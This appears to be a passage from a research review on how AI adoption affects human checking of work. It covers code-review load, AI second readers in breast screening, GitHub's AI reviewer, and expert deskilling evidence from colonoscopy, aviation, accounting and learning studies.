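Some interviewees had also stopped skimming code from colleagues they trusted, because a colleague's record is a poor guide when the reviewer can't tell how closely that person read what the AI wrote. One now reviews every pull request as carefully as an intern's work. This lowers *z* while volume is rising.

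Part of the change looks like management by exception working as intended. AI tools fix many small faults, and 71% of respondents said their reviewing had shifted toward larger questions such as design and intent. But 56% also found review more mentally draining than before, 53% had less patience and focus for it, and 62% said it felt less like mentoring. Respondents who used AI to help them review did not have less trouble keeping up, possibly because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to try it.

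The burden may be uneven. The interviewees complained of repeated mistakes and of authors who ignored their comments, whereas survey respondents, whom the researchers picked at random, met both problems less often than before. The people who review the most may have these problems most often, though they may just work on older code, which AI handles badly. Newman and colleagues did not measure how reviews were divided among people. Only 9% of those they invited took part, so people with complaints may be overrepresented.

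### Between writing code and releasing it

Demirer and colleagues found that developers who had adopted autocomplete and both kinds of agent wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as before and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests, while releases rose by only 30%.

To explain why the gains shrink from step to step, they model each step as a combination of the work that arrives from the step before and the human effort spent on it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. With a value that low, a step's output has a ceiling no matter how much code arrives:

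largest possible output ÷ present output = (1 − *θ*)^(−1/3)

Here *θ* is the percentage by which the step's output rises when incoming work rises by 1%. If *θ* is 0.5, the ceiling is 1.26, so even unlimited code would raise output by only 26% unless people put in more effort or AI took over some of it.

The human bottleneck is inferred from this model, since the study did not count reviewers or their hours. Much of the new code may not have been worth releasing. In four large app marketplaces, more new apps appeared overall, but their total use in the first three months did not grow. The figures can't show whether review is gathering on experts, spreading or getting thinner.

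### Peer review and security reports

Conference peer review shows that reviewing load can spread out at one level while concentrating at another. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) compares records from the 2024 and 2025 editions of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Submissions rose by 59.8%, but the list of reviewers more than doubled after the conference introduced a reciprocal-reviewing rule, which requires people who submit papers to review others. Submissions per listed reviewer therefore fell by at least a fifth.

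The rule did not cover area chairs, who weigh the reviewers' reports and help to decide which papers get in. Their number rose by only 31.9%, and each chair's load rose from 11.6 submissions to 14.1. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, had the same pattern. Gan and Gan don't attribute the growth to AI, but their figures show that counting only reviewers can mislead, because ICLR found thousands of people to write reports far more easily than it found people to settle disagreements between those reports. If the new reviewers are less experienced, their reports may also take each chair longer to weigh.

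The problem is harder for open-source maintainers when people use AI to look for security flaws, because an expert has to examine almost every report. The project behind cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay people who reported flaws in it. According to Xu, Medappa and colleagues, it ended these payments in January 2026 after AI-generated reports overwhelmed its reviewers and gave them nothing they could act on. If one report in 20 describes a real flaw and each report takes two hours to examine, experts spend 40 hours for every flaw they confirm.

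In this case, review work had become concentrated among the few people able to judge the reports, and the project responded by discouraging submissions. That works while most reports are worthless, but it becomes riskier as AI gets better at finding real flaws. Good reports also take more of a maintainer's time than worthless ones, because someone has to write and test a fix as well as confirm the flaw.

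## Are human checkers being replaced?

Organisations short of reviewers can give some checking to software. The best evidence that this can work comes from breast screening. In a large Swedish trial, an AI system made most second readings unnecessary and radiologists found more cancers. Yet hospitals still want more radiologists, and open-source maintainers who adopted an AI reviewer then reviewed slightly more code themselves. In most cases studied so far, people have stopped doing particular checks but kept their jobs.

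### The second reader in breast screening

Several European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely reduce this to one for most women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main results for 105,934 women, who were randomly assigned to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software sorted the examinations into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two. It also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

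In a breast screening trial, about 90% of the examinations in the AI group went to one radiologist each, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. With one reading for 90 women and two for the other ten, 100 women need 110 readings, compared with 200 under double reading. That is 45% fewer, close to the 44% cut in workload that an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, gives for the trial.

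| MASAI result | Two radiologists | With AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers caught (sensitivity) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before a woman's next screening round, or within two years of her final one. The trial showed, as it was designed to, that AI support did not raise their number by more than 20%. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial does not prove that AI support reduces them. The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, so radiologists caught a larger share of cancers, with no more false alarms and little more than half the readings. Because they had the AI system's help throughout, these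 results do not show how well they would have read without it.

A second checker is useful only for the errors that the first one misses. Suppose a radiologist catches 70 of 100 cancers. A second radiologist who is no better might catch 15 of the remaining 30, for a total of 85. An AI system that catches 80 on its own would add less if those 80 included all of the radiologist's 70, because the total would then be only 80. MASAI measured what radiologists and software caught together, so its results account for this overlap. A firm that chooses an AI code reviewer by its solo score could end up with one that catches few additional errors, especially if the reviewer misses the same kinds of errors as the AI that wrote the code.

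### How screening programmes have responded

The Capital Region of Denmark changed how it reads screening mammograms in November 2021, before MASAI had any results. According to *Early indicators of the impact of using AI in mammography screening*, each scan that the AI system scored as likely normal then went to only one radiologist, from a group of 19 senior breast radiologists. In a conference presentation, Vejborg (2026) says the software counts as the first reader of these scans. Two radiologists still read the rest, and a radiologist always makes the final decision.

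After the change, the region found 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, up from 7.0, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. The reading workload fell by a third. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes over the period may have contributed. The arrangement replaced some human readings and concentrated responsibility for others in senior radiologists, because a junior radiologist was never the only person to read a scan.

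Other countries have moved more slowly. In *The future of AI in breast screening*, an interview from Ireland's health service (HSE), Gerald Lip says Sweden is about to switch from two human readers to one plus AI. England began a £10 million trial in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). It will test AI in place of the second reader at 30 sites (Yesil, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, 2026).

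The Dutch government is also preparing to use AI in its programme, but not to solve its present staff shortage. In written answers to the lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer (2025), the health minister said AI could take over from one of the two radiologists, in 2028 at the earliest. That would save radiologists' time but wouldn't shorten the wait for an appointment, because the programme mainly lacks radiographers, who take the images. In the first quarter of 2026, only 32% of invitations went out within the two-year target. A letter from the health ministry, the Ministerie van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport (2026), presents AI partly as preparation for a future shortage of radiologists. A programme that expects to lose radiologists anyway can use AI to continue checking images without dismissing anyone.

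### Demand for radiologists

In September 2025, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that US programmes had offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year, 4% more than the year before. Radiologists' average income had reached $520,000, about 48% above its 2015 level. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomes the English screening trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

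Breast screening is a small part of radiology, and reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. When software takes over second readings, a hospital with a backlog can give its radiologists other scans to read. Rising pay and more training places therefore don't rule out a real loss of human checking in one task, but they do suggest that the people who did the checking are still available, at least while the backlog lasts.

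### AI reviewers on GitHub

GitHub released the AI tool Copilot Reviewer in February 2025. It comments on a pull request within minutes, but a human maintainer still decides whether to merge it. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) compared 689 maintainers who started using the tool with 1,902 who did not, over two years and about 975,000 pull requests.

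By this estimate, adoption led maintainers to review about 10% more pull requests, and each pull request received 14% more comments. The typical maintainer in the sample handled one or two pull requests a month, so the increase is roughly one extra every four months. If the comment count includes the AI reviewer's own comments, the 14% increase is weak evidence of more human effort.

The extra work came from people at first and later from bots. Pull requests from human accounts jumped in the first month, then fell below the level of the comparison group, while those from bots kept rising. Most of these bots follow fixed rules to do routine maintenance, so the increase does not reflect a surge in work from AI agents. Human contributors also submitted smaller changes, with 14% fewer added lines. Maintainers merged human contributions slightly sooner when Copilot had reviewed them, but bots'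 contributions took longer.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the tool speeds up review but adds to the maintainers' burden by encouraging more submissions. The early jump may also reflect when maintainers choose to adopt the tool, since they might switch it on because they expect a busy month. A further test accounting for how heavily each maintainer used the tool does not settle the matter. The paper marks the test's estimate for human contributions as highly significant, but the standard error is larger than the estimate, so either the significance marking or the standard error must be wrong.

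Copilot Reviewer added to the maintainers' own checking in these projects rather than replacing it, since maintainers have to look at a pull request at least briefly to merge it. The customer-support software company that He and colleagues studied, however, let many changes through without any human review.

### From generalist to specialist graders

AI companies pay people to grade their models' answers and then train the models on the grades. In September 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had laid off about 500 of these graders, roughly a third of the team. The company was cutting back on generalists, who worked on all sorts of material, and said it would expand its specialist team tenfold, in subjects such as science, finance and medicine.

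One explanation is that models had become good enough at everyday questions that they learned little from generalists' grades, while doctors could still find faults in medical answers. That would be a form of concentration. But the planned hiring may not have happened, and AI companies also buy grading from contractors, so cuts at one company do not show how the total number of graders changed.

### Employment in jobs that evaluate

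If software were displacing checkers across the economy, occupations that consist mostly of evaluation should be doing badly. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, measured how much of each occupation is execution and how much is evaluation. A language model scored all 19,265 task statements in O\*NET, a US database of what people do in each occupation, on a scale from judging work to producing it. Four people scored a random sample of 200 statements, and their average correlated 0.81 with the model's scores. The concept is hard to define precisely, though, as pairs of scorers differed by an average of 24 points out of 100.

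By this measure, the average white-collar occupation is 62% execution. Employment grew faster in occupations with more evaluation in every period Gan examined. Where the execution share was ten percentage points lower, employment grew faster by about 0.9 percentage points a year in 2012–2016, 1.4 in 2016–2019, 1.0 in 2019–2022 and 1.4 in 2022–2025.

White-collar work was shifting toward evaluation a decade before anyone used AI agents. Gan found no change in this trend after 2022, but the test could detect only a change nearly as large as the trend itself. The pattern comes mostly from differences between broad groups of occupations, such as management and office support. Within these groups, it shrinks by four fifths and is no longer statistically significant. Gan does not attribute any of the shift to AI.

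These figures do not show employers cutting evaluators in general, but they cover much more than the checking of AI work, because a doctor's diagnosis and a manager's approval both count as evaluation. Some smaller groups, including underwriters, credit analysts and financial examiners, look more exposed because they do relatively little execution and AI can do a large share of their tasks. Gan's economic model cannot predict whether these groups will keep their evaluation work, because Gan assumes that some evaluation always stays with people, for reasons such as legal liability.

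### The Codifier's Curse

When an expert corrects an AI system, the employer can train the system on the correction, and the system may then handle similar cases without the expert. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Catalini, Hui and Wu, calls this the Codifier's Curse. Experts can foresee this and still take part, because each earns money from the corrections now, while the loss of work comes later and falls on the whole profession. An expert who refuses also gains little if a colleague agrees. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect the Codifier's Curse to help produce a "shrinking, over-leveraged layer of humans" who vouch for what machines do.

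Whether that layer shrinks depends on how quickly new kinds of difficult case appear. Suppose a firm's experts handle 100 kinds of case, and each year their corrections let the AI system take over a fifth of them. If 20 new kinds appear each year, the experts always have 100, though the mix changes. If only five appear, they have about 50 after five years and eventually 25. In general, the number of kinds the experts handle settles at the number of new kinds per year divided by the share the system takes over each year.

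New kinds of cases can arise when a law changes, a new drug appears, or agents are given new work. Experts in a field with stable rules should therefore lose work to automation faster than experts in a field that keeps changing. Within any field, experts' corrections should lead to automation soonest in tasks where the verdict contains everything the system needs to learn. A credit analyst who overrules a loan decision and records only "reject" gives the system less to learn from than one who also records the reason.

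The evidence suggests that experts' work has shifted to different tasks more than it has shrunk, though none of it tests the mechanism directly. Most developers in Newman and colleagues' survey said their reviewing had shifted from small faults toward design and intent. xAI's demand for graders shifted from everyday questions to specialist ones. There the work went to different people, since a generalist who loses a grading job cannot simply start grading medical answers. Generalists had less grading work, even though the company's need for human judgement may have grown.

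A firm could test the curse on its own records by sorting expert-corrected cases by kind and checking whether the next version of the system sent experts fewer of each. It would also have to count the new kinds of cases that arrived in the meantime and note who handled them. A fall in total corrections would not be enough evidence, because the system might instead have stopped sending experts cases that needed their review.

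### When replacement costs oversight capacity

An automated checker can free experts for other work or reduce a department's spare capacity, depending on what the department does with the hours saved. A department whose ten radiologists do nothing but double reading would need the time of only five or six to screen the same number of women with AI support like that in the MASAI trial. If the department keeps all ten, it can move the saved hours to difficult scans and return to double reading whenever the software fails. If it keeps only six, it can still read every scan once during a failure, but it can double-read very few. Both departments would report the same results on an ordinary day, and the smaller one would cost less.

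Experts who no longer handle routine cases spend more of their time on hard ones, which is a gain if the software reliably separates the two. If it does not, some hard cases go through as routine, and the experts never see them. Radiologists in MASAI still read every scan at least once, so they had a chance to catch such mistakes, but no one has that chance when a code change skips human review.

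An organisation can restore some of that chance with little extra work by having people read a random sample of what the software passed. At He and colleagues' company, 99 of every 310 pull requests had no human review. Reading one in ten of those would add about ten reviews to the 211 that people were already doing. Reviewers would catch only about a tenth of the errors that the software let through, but the company could use the results to estimate the total.

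## Do experts lose skill when AI does the work?

Reviewing a random sample of the work an automated checker has passed helps only if the reviewer can still judge that work. Studies of airline pilots show that professionals get worse at tasks they rarely practise. The evidence that using AI causes this decline in experts is weaker. In the best-known study, experienced doctors began using AI on some days, and within about three months they found fewer precancerous growths than before when working without it. Two other studies of the same procedure found no such decline.

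### Lost skill and what can look like it

Bainbridge's warning that skills fade without use also applies to the knowledge people need for checking. *The oversight paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion article, gives the example of a lawyer who may lose the feel for a strategic omission after two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them. Problems are likely to start with omissions because a reviewer sees only the clauses that are there and doesn't have to decide on each one, as a drafter does.

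A reviewer who starts missing more errors may not have lost skill. At least four problems can cause this, and practice without AI is the obvious remedy for only one.

| Problem | What has changed | How to test for it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | The expert does the task worse even when trying hard | Test the expert without AI, with full information and enough time | Regular practice without AI |
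| Reduced effort | The expert searches less carefully or gives up sooner | See whether performance recovers with a reason to try harder | Incentives and feedback on missed errors |
| Automation bias | The expert accepts wrong output or misses what the AI did not flag | Plant errors in the AI's output and compare with unaided work | Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's |
| Lost situation awareness | The expert does not know what the system has been doing | Interrupt the work and ask the expert to take over | Clear records and time to catch up |

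Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. According to Mitchell and colleagues, it declines when people stop taking part in a process and only receive information about it. An accountant who takes over an agent's half-finished reconciliation may know every rule and still not know which entries the agent has changed. A log of the changes would help with that, but more accounting practice would not.

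Automation bias can also affect people who have kept their skills. The World Economic Forum article cites simulator studies in which professional pilots overlooked problems that the automation had missed, or followed its faulty prompts. They made such errors about 55% of the time, even though they had the information to catch them.

Effort is the hardest of the four to distinguish from skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI improved their results while they had it, but afterwards they did worse without it and gave up more readily. People are unlikely to lose reading skills during an experiment, so the decline probably reflects reduced effort. Liu attributes it to people getting used to immediate answers from AI.

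### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. The software marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. Once it was introduced, the date of the examination determined whether it was on. The study covers 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the change and 648 from the three months after, all performed by the same 19 doctors.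 Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms barely changed the result. Most of the doctors got worse, and four improved.

A before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI caused the drop, and other things changed over the same period. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. Total colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or busier doctors may have spent less time looking. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each inspection took and did not know why 37% of the patients had come.

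The size of the drop also varied widely between centres.

| Centre | Unaided detection rate before AI | Unaided detection rate after AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| All | 28.4% | 22.4% |

Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. Doctors there may have had more skill to lose, but unusually high rates also tend to move back towards the average by chance. Among the 19 doctors, the five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two thirds of the overall drop in detections. The decline among the 14 men was not statistically significant.

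Even if AI did cause the drop, a loss of attention on the days without AI is a better explanation than lack of practice. The doctors still did 648 unaided colonoscopies in the second period, down by less than a fifth from the first, and that figure leaves out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget how to spot an adenoma with that much practice. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused.

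The detection rate in colonoscopies with AI is another reason for caution. It was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% that doctors achieved before they had any AI, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Something that affected every patient in the second period, such as hurried inspections, could explain the lower rate, but so could a decline in the doctors' own performance that the software only partly offset. In a reply to letters about the study, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) under the same title, Budzyń and two co-authors described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

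### Two studies that found no decline

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers three years at a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. In 4,712 matched colonoscopies, doctors who had high detection rates before the centre introduced AI kept improving in the rooms without it, while doctors who had low rates showed no significant change there.

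Over three years, doctors could have improved for reasons unrelated to AI, and that improvement could hide some loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* also notes that the research team included people who had developed the software. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, reports that doctors without AI found significantly more of the larger adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. If so, doctors perform worse while using AI, which is a different problem from losing the ability to work without it.

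A Norwegian trial tested the same doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors and measured the share in which the doctor found at least one polyp 5 millimetres or larger, a measure that does not depend on laboratory results. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, but after they stopped using it, their rate was no different from their rate before AI, once adjusted for the patients they saw.

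The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as many percentage points as the Polish doctors lost.

The results of the Polish and Norwegian studies, both of which Yuichi Mori worked on, need not conflict. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would be less reassuring about oversight than about skill, because a reviewer has to catch an AI system's faults while everyone is using it.

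The Norwegian experts may also have relied little on AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. For *When AI Meets Expertise* (2026), Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian doctors who had used such software. Early-career doctors often responded to every alert, while most late-career doctors found the alerts distracting and stopped using the software. An expert can ignore alerts and keep working as before, but someone who hands a whole task to an agent no longer does it. The colonoscopy results may therefore understate how much skill experts could lose by using agents, which none of these studies tested.

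### Radiology and pathology

In other medical fields, most of the evidence concerns errors doctors make while working with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on unaided skill after exposure to AI. Sánchez selected the studies without a second reviewer, did not aim to be exhaustive, and missed the Japanese and Norwegian results, which were already out.

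The review gives an example of automation bias without loss of skill. Ten British breast-screening readers examined the same mammograms with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. The readers could evidently find many of these cancers on their own, so the lower rate with prompts does not show a loss of skill.

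In another experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested rating that they believed came from AI. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 45.5% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 19.8% and 79.7%. Experience gave some protection, but the researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, a much higher error rate than a system in clinical use would have. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which bad advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from AI or a human expert.

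Reviews sometimes present such results as evidence of deskilling. Heudel's *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, a review of the risk that physicians lose expertise, groups the Polish study with two other findings: false-positive recalls rose 12% when radiologists saw wrong AI prompts, and pathologists under time pressure reversed more than 30% of diagnoses. Neither figure shows what doctors can do alone after months or years of working with AI. In pathology, deskilling is still a prediction. *Perineural invasion in solid tumors*, a review of how cancers grow along nerves, warns that pathologists who leave routine screening to AI may lose the ability to detect subtle cases, and so to notice the AI's errors.

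### Airline pilots

Aviation has a longer record of experts supervising automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched on. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

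These are the pilots' skills that most resemble reviewing an agent's work, because a reviewer also has to keep track of a process, work out what should happen next and notice when a source of information has become unreliable. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks. That suggests attentive supervision may help preserve the skills, although inattentive pilots might have been weaker to begin with.

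Manual skills fade too. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) measured how far 126 airline pilots strayed from the ideal path when they flew an instrument approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few landings a month, strayed further than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school, which supports the aviation rules that require recent practice as well as a licence.

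The two studies are compatible, because pilots can become less precise and still fly adequately. But neither study followed the same pilots over time, and long-haul and short-haul pilots differ in more than practice, including the aircraft they fly. The long-haul result is better evidence about the effect of rarely landing by hand than about the effect of automation, because a pilot with few flights would get little practice even in an older, less automated aircraft.

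### An accounting firm without its software

Loss of skill can go unnoticed for years in an office because no one has to work without the software. In research that began with a 2018 paper, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm that had automated part of its work with a conventional program, not AI. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) reports that the accountants had used it continuously for more than a decade. When they had to do without it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

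Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, explain the loss of skill as a feedback loop. As the accountants came to rely on the program, they paid less attention to what it was doing, did less to maintain their own competence and checked its output less carefully. Each of these changes made them more dependent on the program. The output gave managers no reason to worry, so the firm did not realize it needed the skill until the skill was gone.

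A single case cannot show how often or how quickly experts lose skill, and no one had tested the accountants' skills at the start. After ten years, some staff may never have learned to do the tasks by hand. The case is still stronger evidence of lost skill than the Polish study, because people who have forgotten a procedure cannot recover it by paying closer attention.

Hospitals could also miss a decline in their doctors' skill. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, in which the detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at sites that received AI and fell slightly at other sites. That is good for patients, but the overall rate would still have risen if the doctors' unaided performance were declining. Only the results from days without AI would reveal the decline.

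### Consultants who used AI in different ways

Experienced professionals differ in which part of the work they give to AI. In *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) observed 244 consultants using GPT-4 to solve a business problem and write a memo for a chief executive. The consultants had the same tools and task but fell into three groups.

| Style | Share | How they worked | Reported effect on expertise |
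|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborgs | 60% | Worked with AI at every step, questioning its answers | Kept their business knowledge and learned to use AI better |
| Centaurs | 14% | Used AI for selected tasks and controlled the method themselves | Deepened their business knowledge |
| Self-automators | 27% | Gave AI whole workflows and accepted the results with few edits | Gained neither kind of skill |

Centaurs were the most likely to recommend the right brand. Cyborgs checked the AI's answers more than self-automators did, but often by asking the AI to check its own work, and its replies sometimes led them to accept a wrong answer.

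These results support the idea that experts can use AI without losing their expertise, and that they may add to it. They are weaker evidence about cause and effect because the consultants chose their own styles, so the centaurs may have been more knowledgeable or more careful from the start. Candelon and colleagues also don't report testing what the consultants could do without AI before and after the task. One task is too short for anyone to lose a professional skill, and the problem reported for the self-automators was that they missed a chance to learn.

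Agents make the centaur style harder to maintain. Centaurs decided both what to do and how to do it, while Claude Code users in Anthropic's study made only about 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. They divided decisions with AI more like cyborgs, who chose the goals but left much of the method to AI. Users who also stop questioning the agent's choices work like self-automators, even if they still set every goal.

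To show that a way of using AI builds skill, a study would need to compare similar experts who work with and without it for months, then test them all without AI. The closest evidence comes from the high detectors in Okumura and colleagues' study, but that study did not separate what AI taught them from what they would have learned anyway. In the Norwegian trial, neither group did significantly better after using AI than before.

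### Skills that experts can afford to lose

Losing a skill is not always a problem, and few people mind that satellite navigation has made them worse at reading maps. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that doctors who leave part of a task to reliable software can focus on something more useful. A doctor who spends less effort scanning each frame for polyps might inspect the folds of the bowel more thoroughly or judge better which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills people need when the software is absent or misleading.

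To apply to oversight, this argument needs evidence that people can recognise bad output without the lost skill. An accountant may no longer need to calculate depreciation quickly by hand, but still has to know which method applies to a building and which to a van. A firm could test this by planting errors in an AI system's output and giving it to two groups, one that still practises the skill and one that has stopped. If both groups catch the same share of the errors, the firm doesn't need to maintain the skill for checking, though it may still want people who can do the work when the system is down.

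Colonoscopy is a difficult case for the argument, because doctors need the same skill to notice polyps that AI misses as to find polyps without AI. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy after AI was introduced as before, so perhaps they missed only less dangerous growths. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the data are compatible with the rate having risen or fallen by nearly half.

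### Whether checking keeps a skill alive

Reviewing might be enough to keep experts skilled, most plausibly where checking the work is almost the same as doing it. A radiologist checking a scan that software has already read still practices looking for cancer, as long as the software's marks don't replace the radiologist's own search. Reviewing a contract or a program is less like writing one, because the reviewer starts from someone else's solution instead of having to find one.

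Whether experts keep their skill also depends on how they review. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Reviewing like that saves time but exercises little of a developer's knowledge. Reviewers may also never hear about the errors they let through, whereas a programmer whose code crashes learns of the mistake at once, so reviewers can keep missing the same kind of error for years. An organisation that plants errors to measure how many its reviewers catch could also show them the ones they missed.

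To show that reviewing alone keeps experts skilled, researchers would need to randomly assign some experienced reviewers to only review and others to also do part of the work. A year later, both groups would look for planted errors in unfamiliar work without AI. If the groups did equally well, the experts who receive most of the review work would also be the most likely to stay good at it. If the review-only group fell behind, an organisation that reserved its best experts for review would gradually make them worse at it.

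## Are new experts still being trained?

Even if reviewing keeps today's experts skilled, they will eventually retire and need replacing. Beginners have usually become experts by doing simple work for people who know more, and agents now do much of that work. In experiments, people who let AI do a task learn less than people who work without AI, while those who ask AI for hints or explanations usually learn about as much, and sometimes more. Young workers' employment has also fallen in some of the occupations most exposed to AI, but it is unclear how much of the fall AI caused.

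### Developers learning an unfamiliar tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested the skills that people need to check code. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using Trio, a library of Python code that helps a program do several things at once. None had used it before. A random half had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution, while the other half had only the instructions and web search. After up to 35 minutes of work, everyone took a quiz without AI on finding faults, reading code and the ideas behind Trio.

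Programmers with the AI assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than those without it (p = 0.01), and they weren't significantly faster at the tasks. The paper calls the gap in scores a 17% difference, and later papers repeat that figure, but 4.15 out of 27 is about 15 percentage points. That matches the group averages The Decoder reports, around 50% with AI and 65% without. The gap was widest on the debugging questions.

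Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they made more mistakes. The typical programmer in that group had to resolve three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Programmers couldn't fix some of these errors without understanding how Trio works.

From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of the AI users into six styles.

| Style | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
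|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began by asking questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had AI find and fix faults repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

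The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. But the groups are tiny, and because people chose their own styles, the high scorers may already have been more curious or capable.

More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience. The experiment therefore shows how working programmers learn a new tool in an hour, but a beginner must learn much more to become an engineer. The assistant was also a chatbot rather than an agent, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because agents require even less of the user.

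### Answers, hints and explanations

Liu's experiments, in which people did worse and gave up sooner after losing access to AI, also suggest that the kind of help matters. In the largest one, on fractions, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65% of the test problems on their own, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints and 77% for people who never had AI. The groups had similar scores beforehand, but the people with AI chose how to use it, so motivation could explain part of the gap.

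A trial by Bastani and colleagues, summarised in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), avoided this problem by randomly assigning the kind of help that about 1,000 high-school mathematics students received. Students who used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students who practised without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores. Hints seem to have prevented the harm, but the practice gains did not carry over to the exam, so a manager who judged trainees by their AI-assisted work would have overrated both groups.

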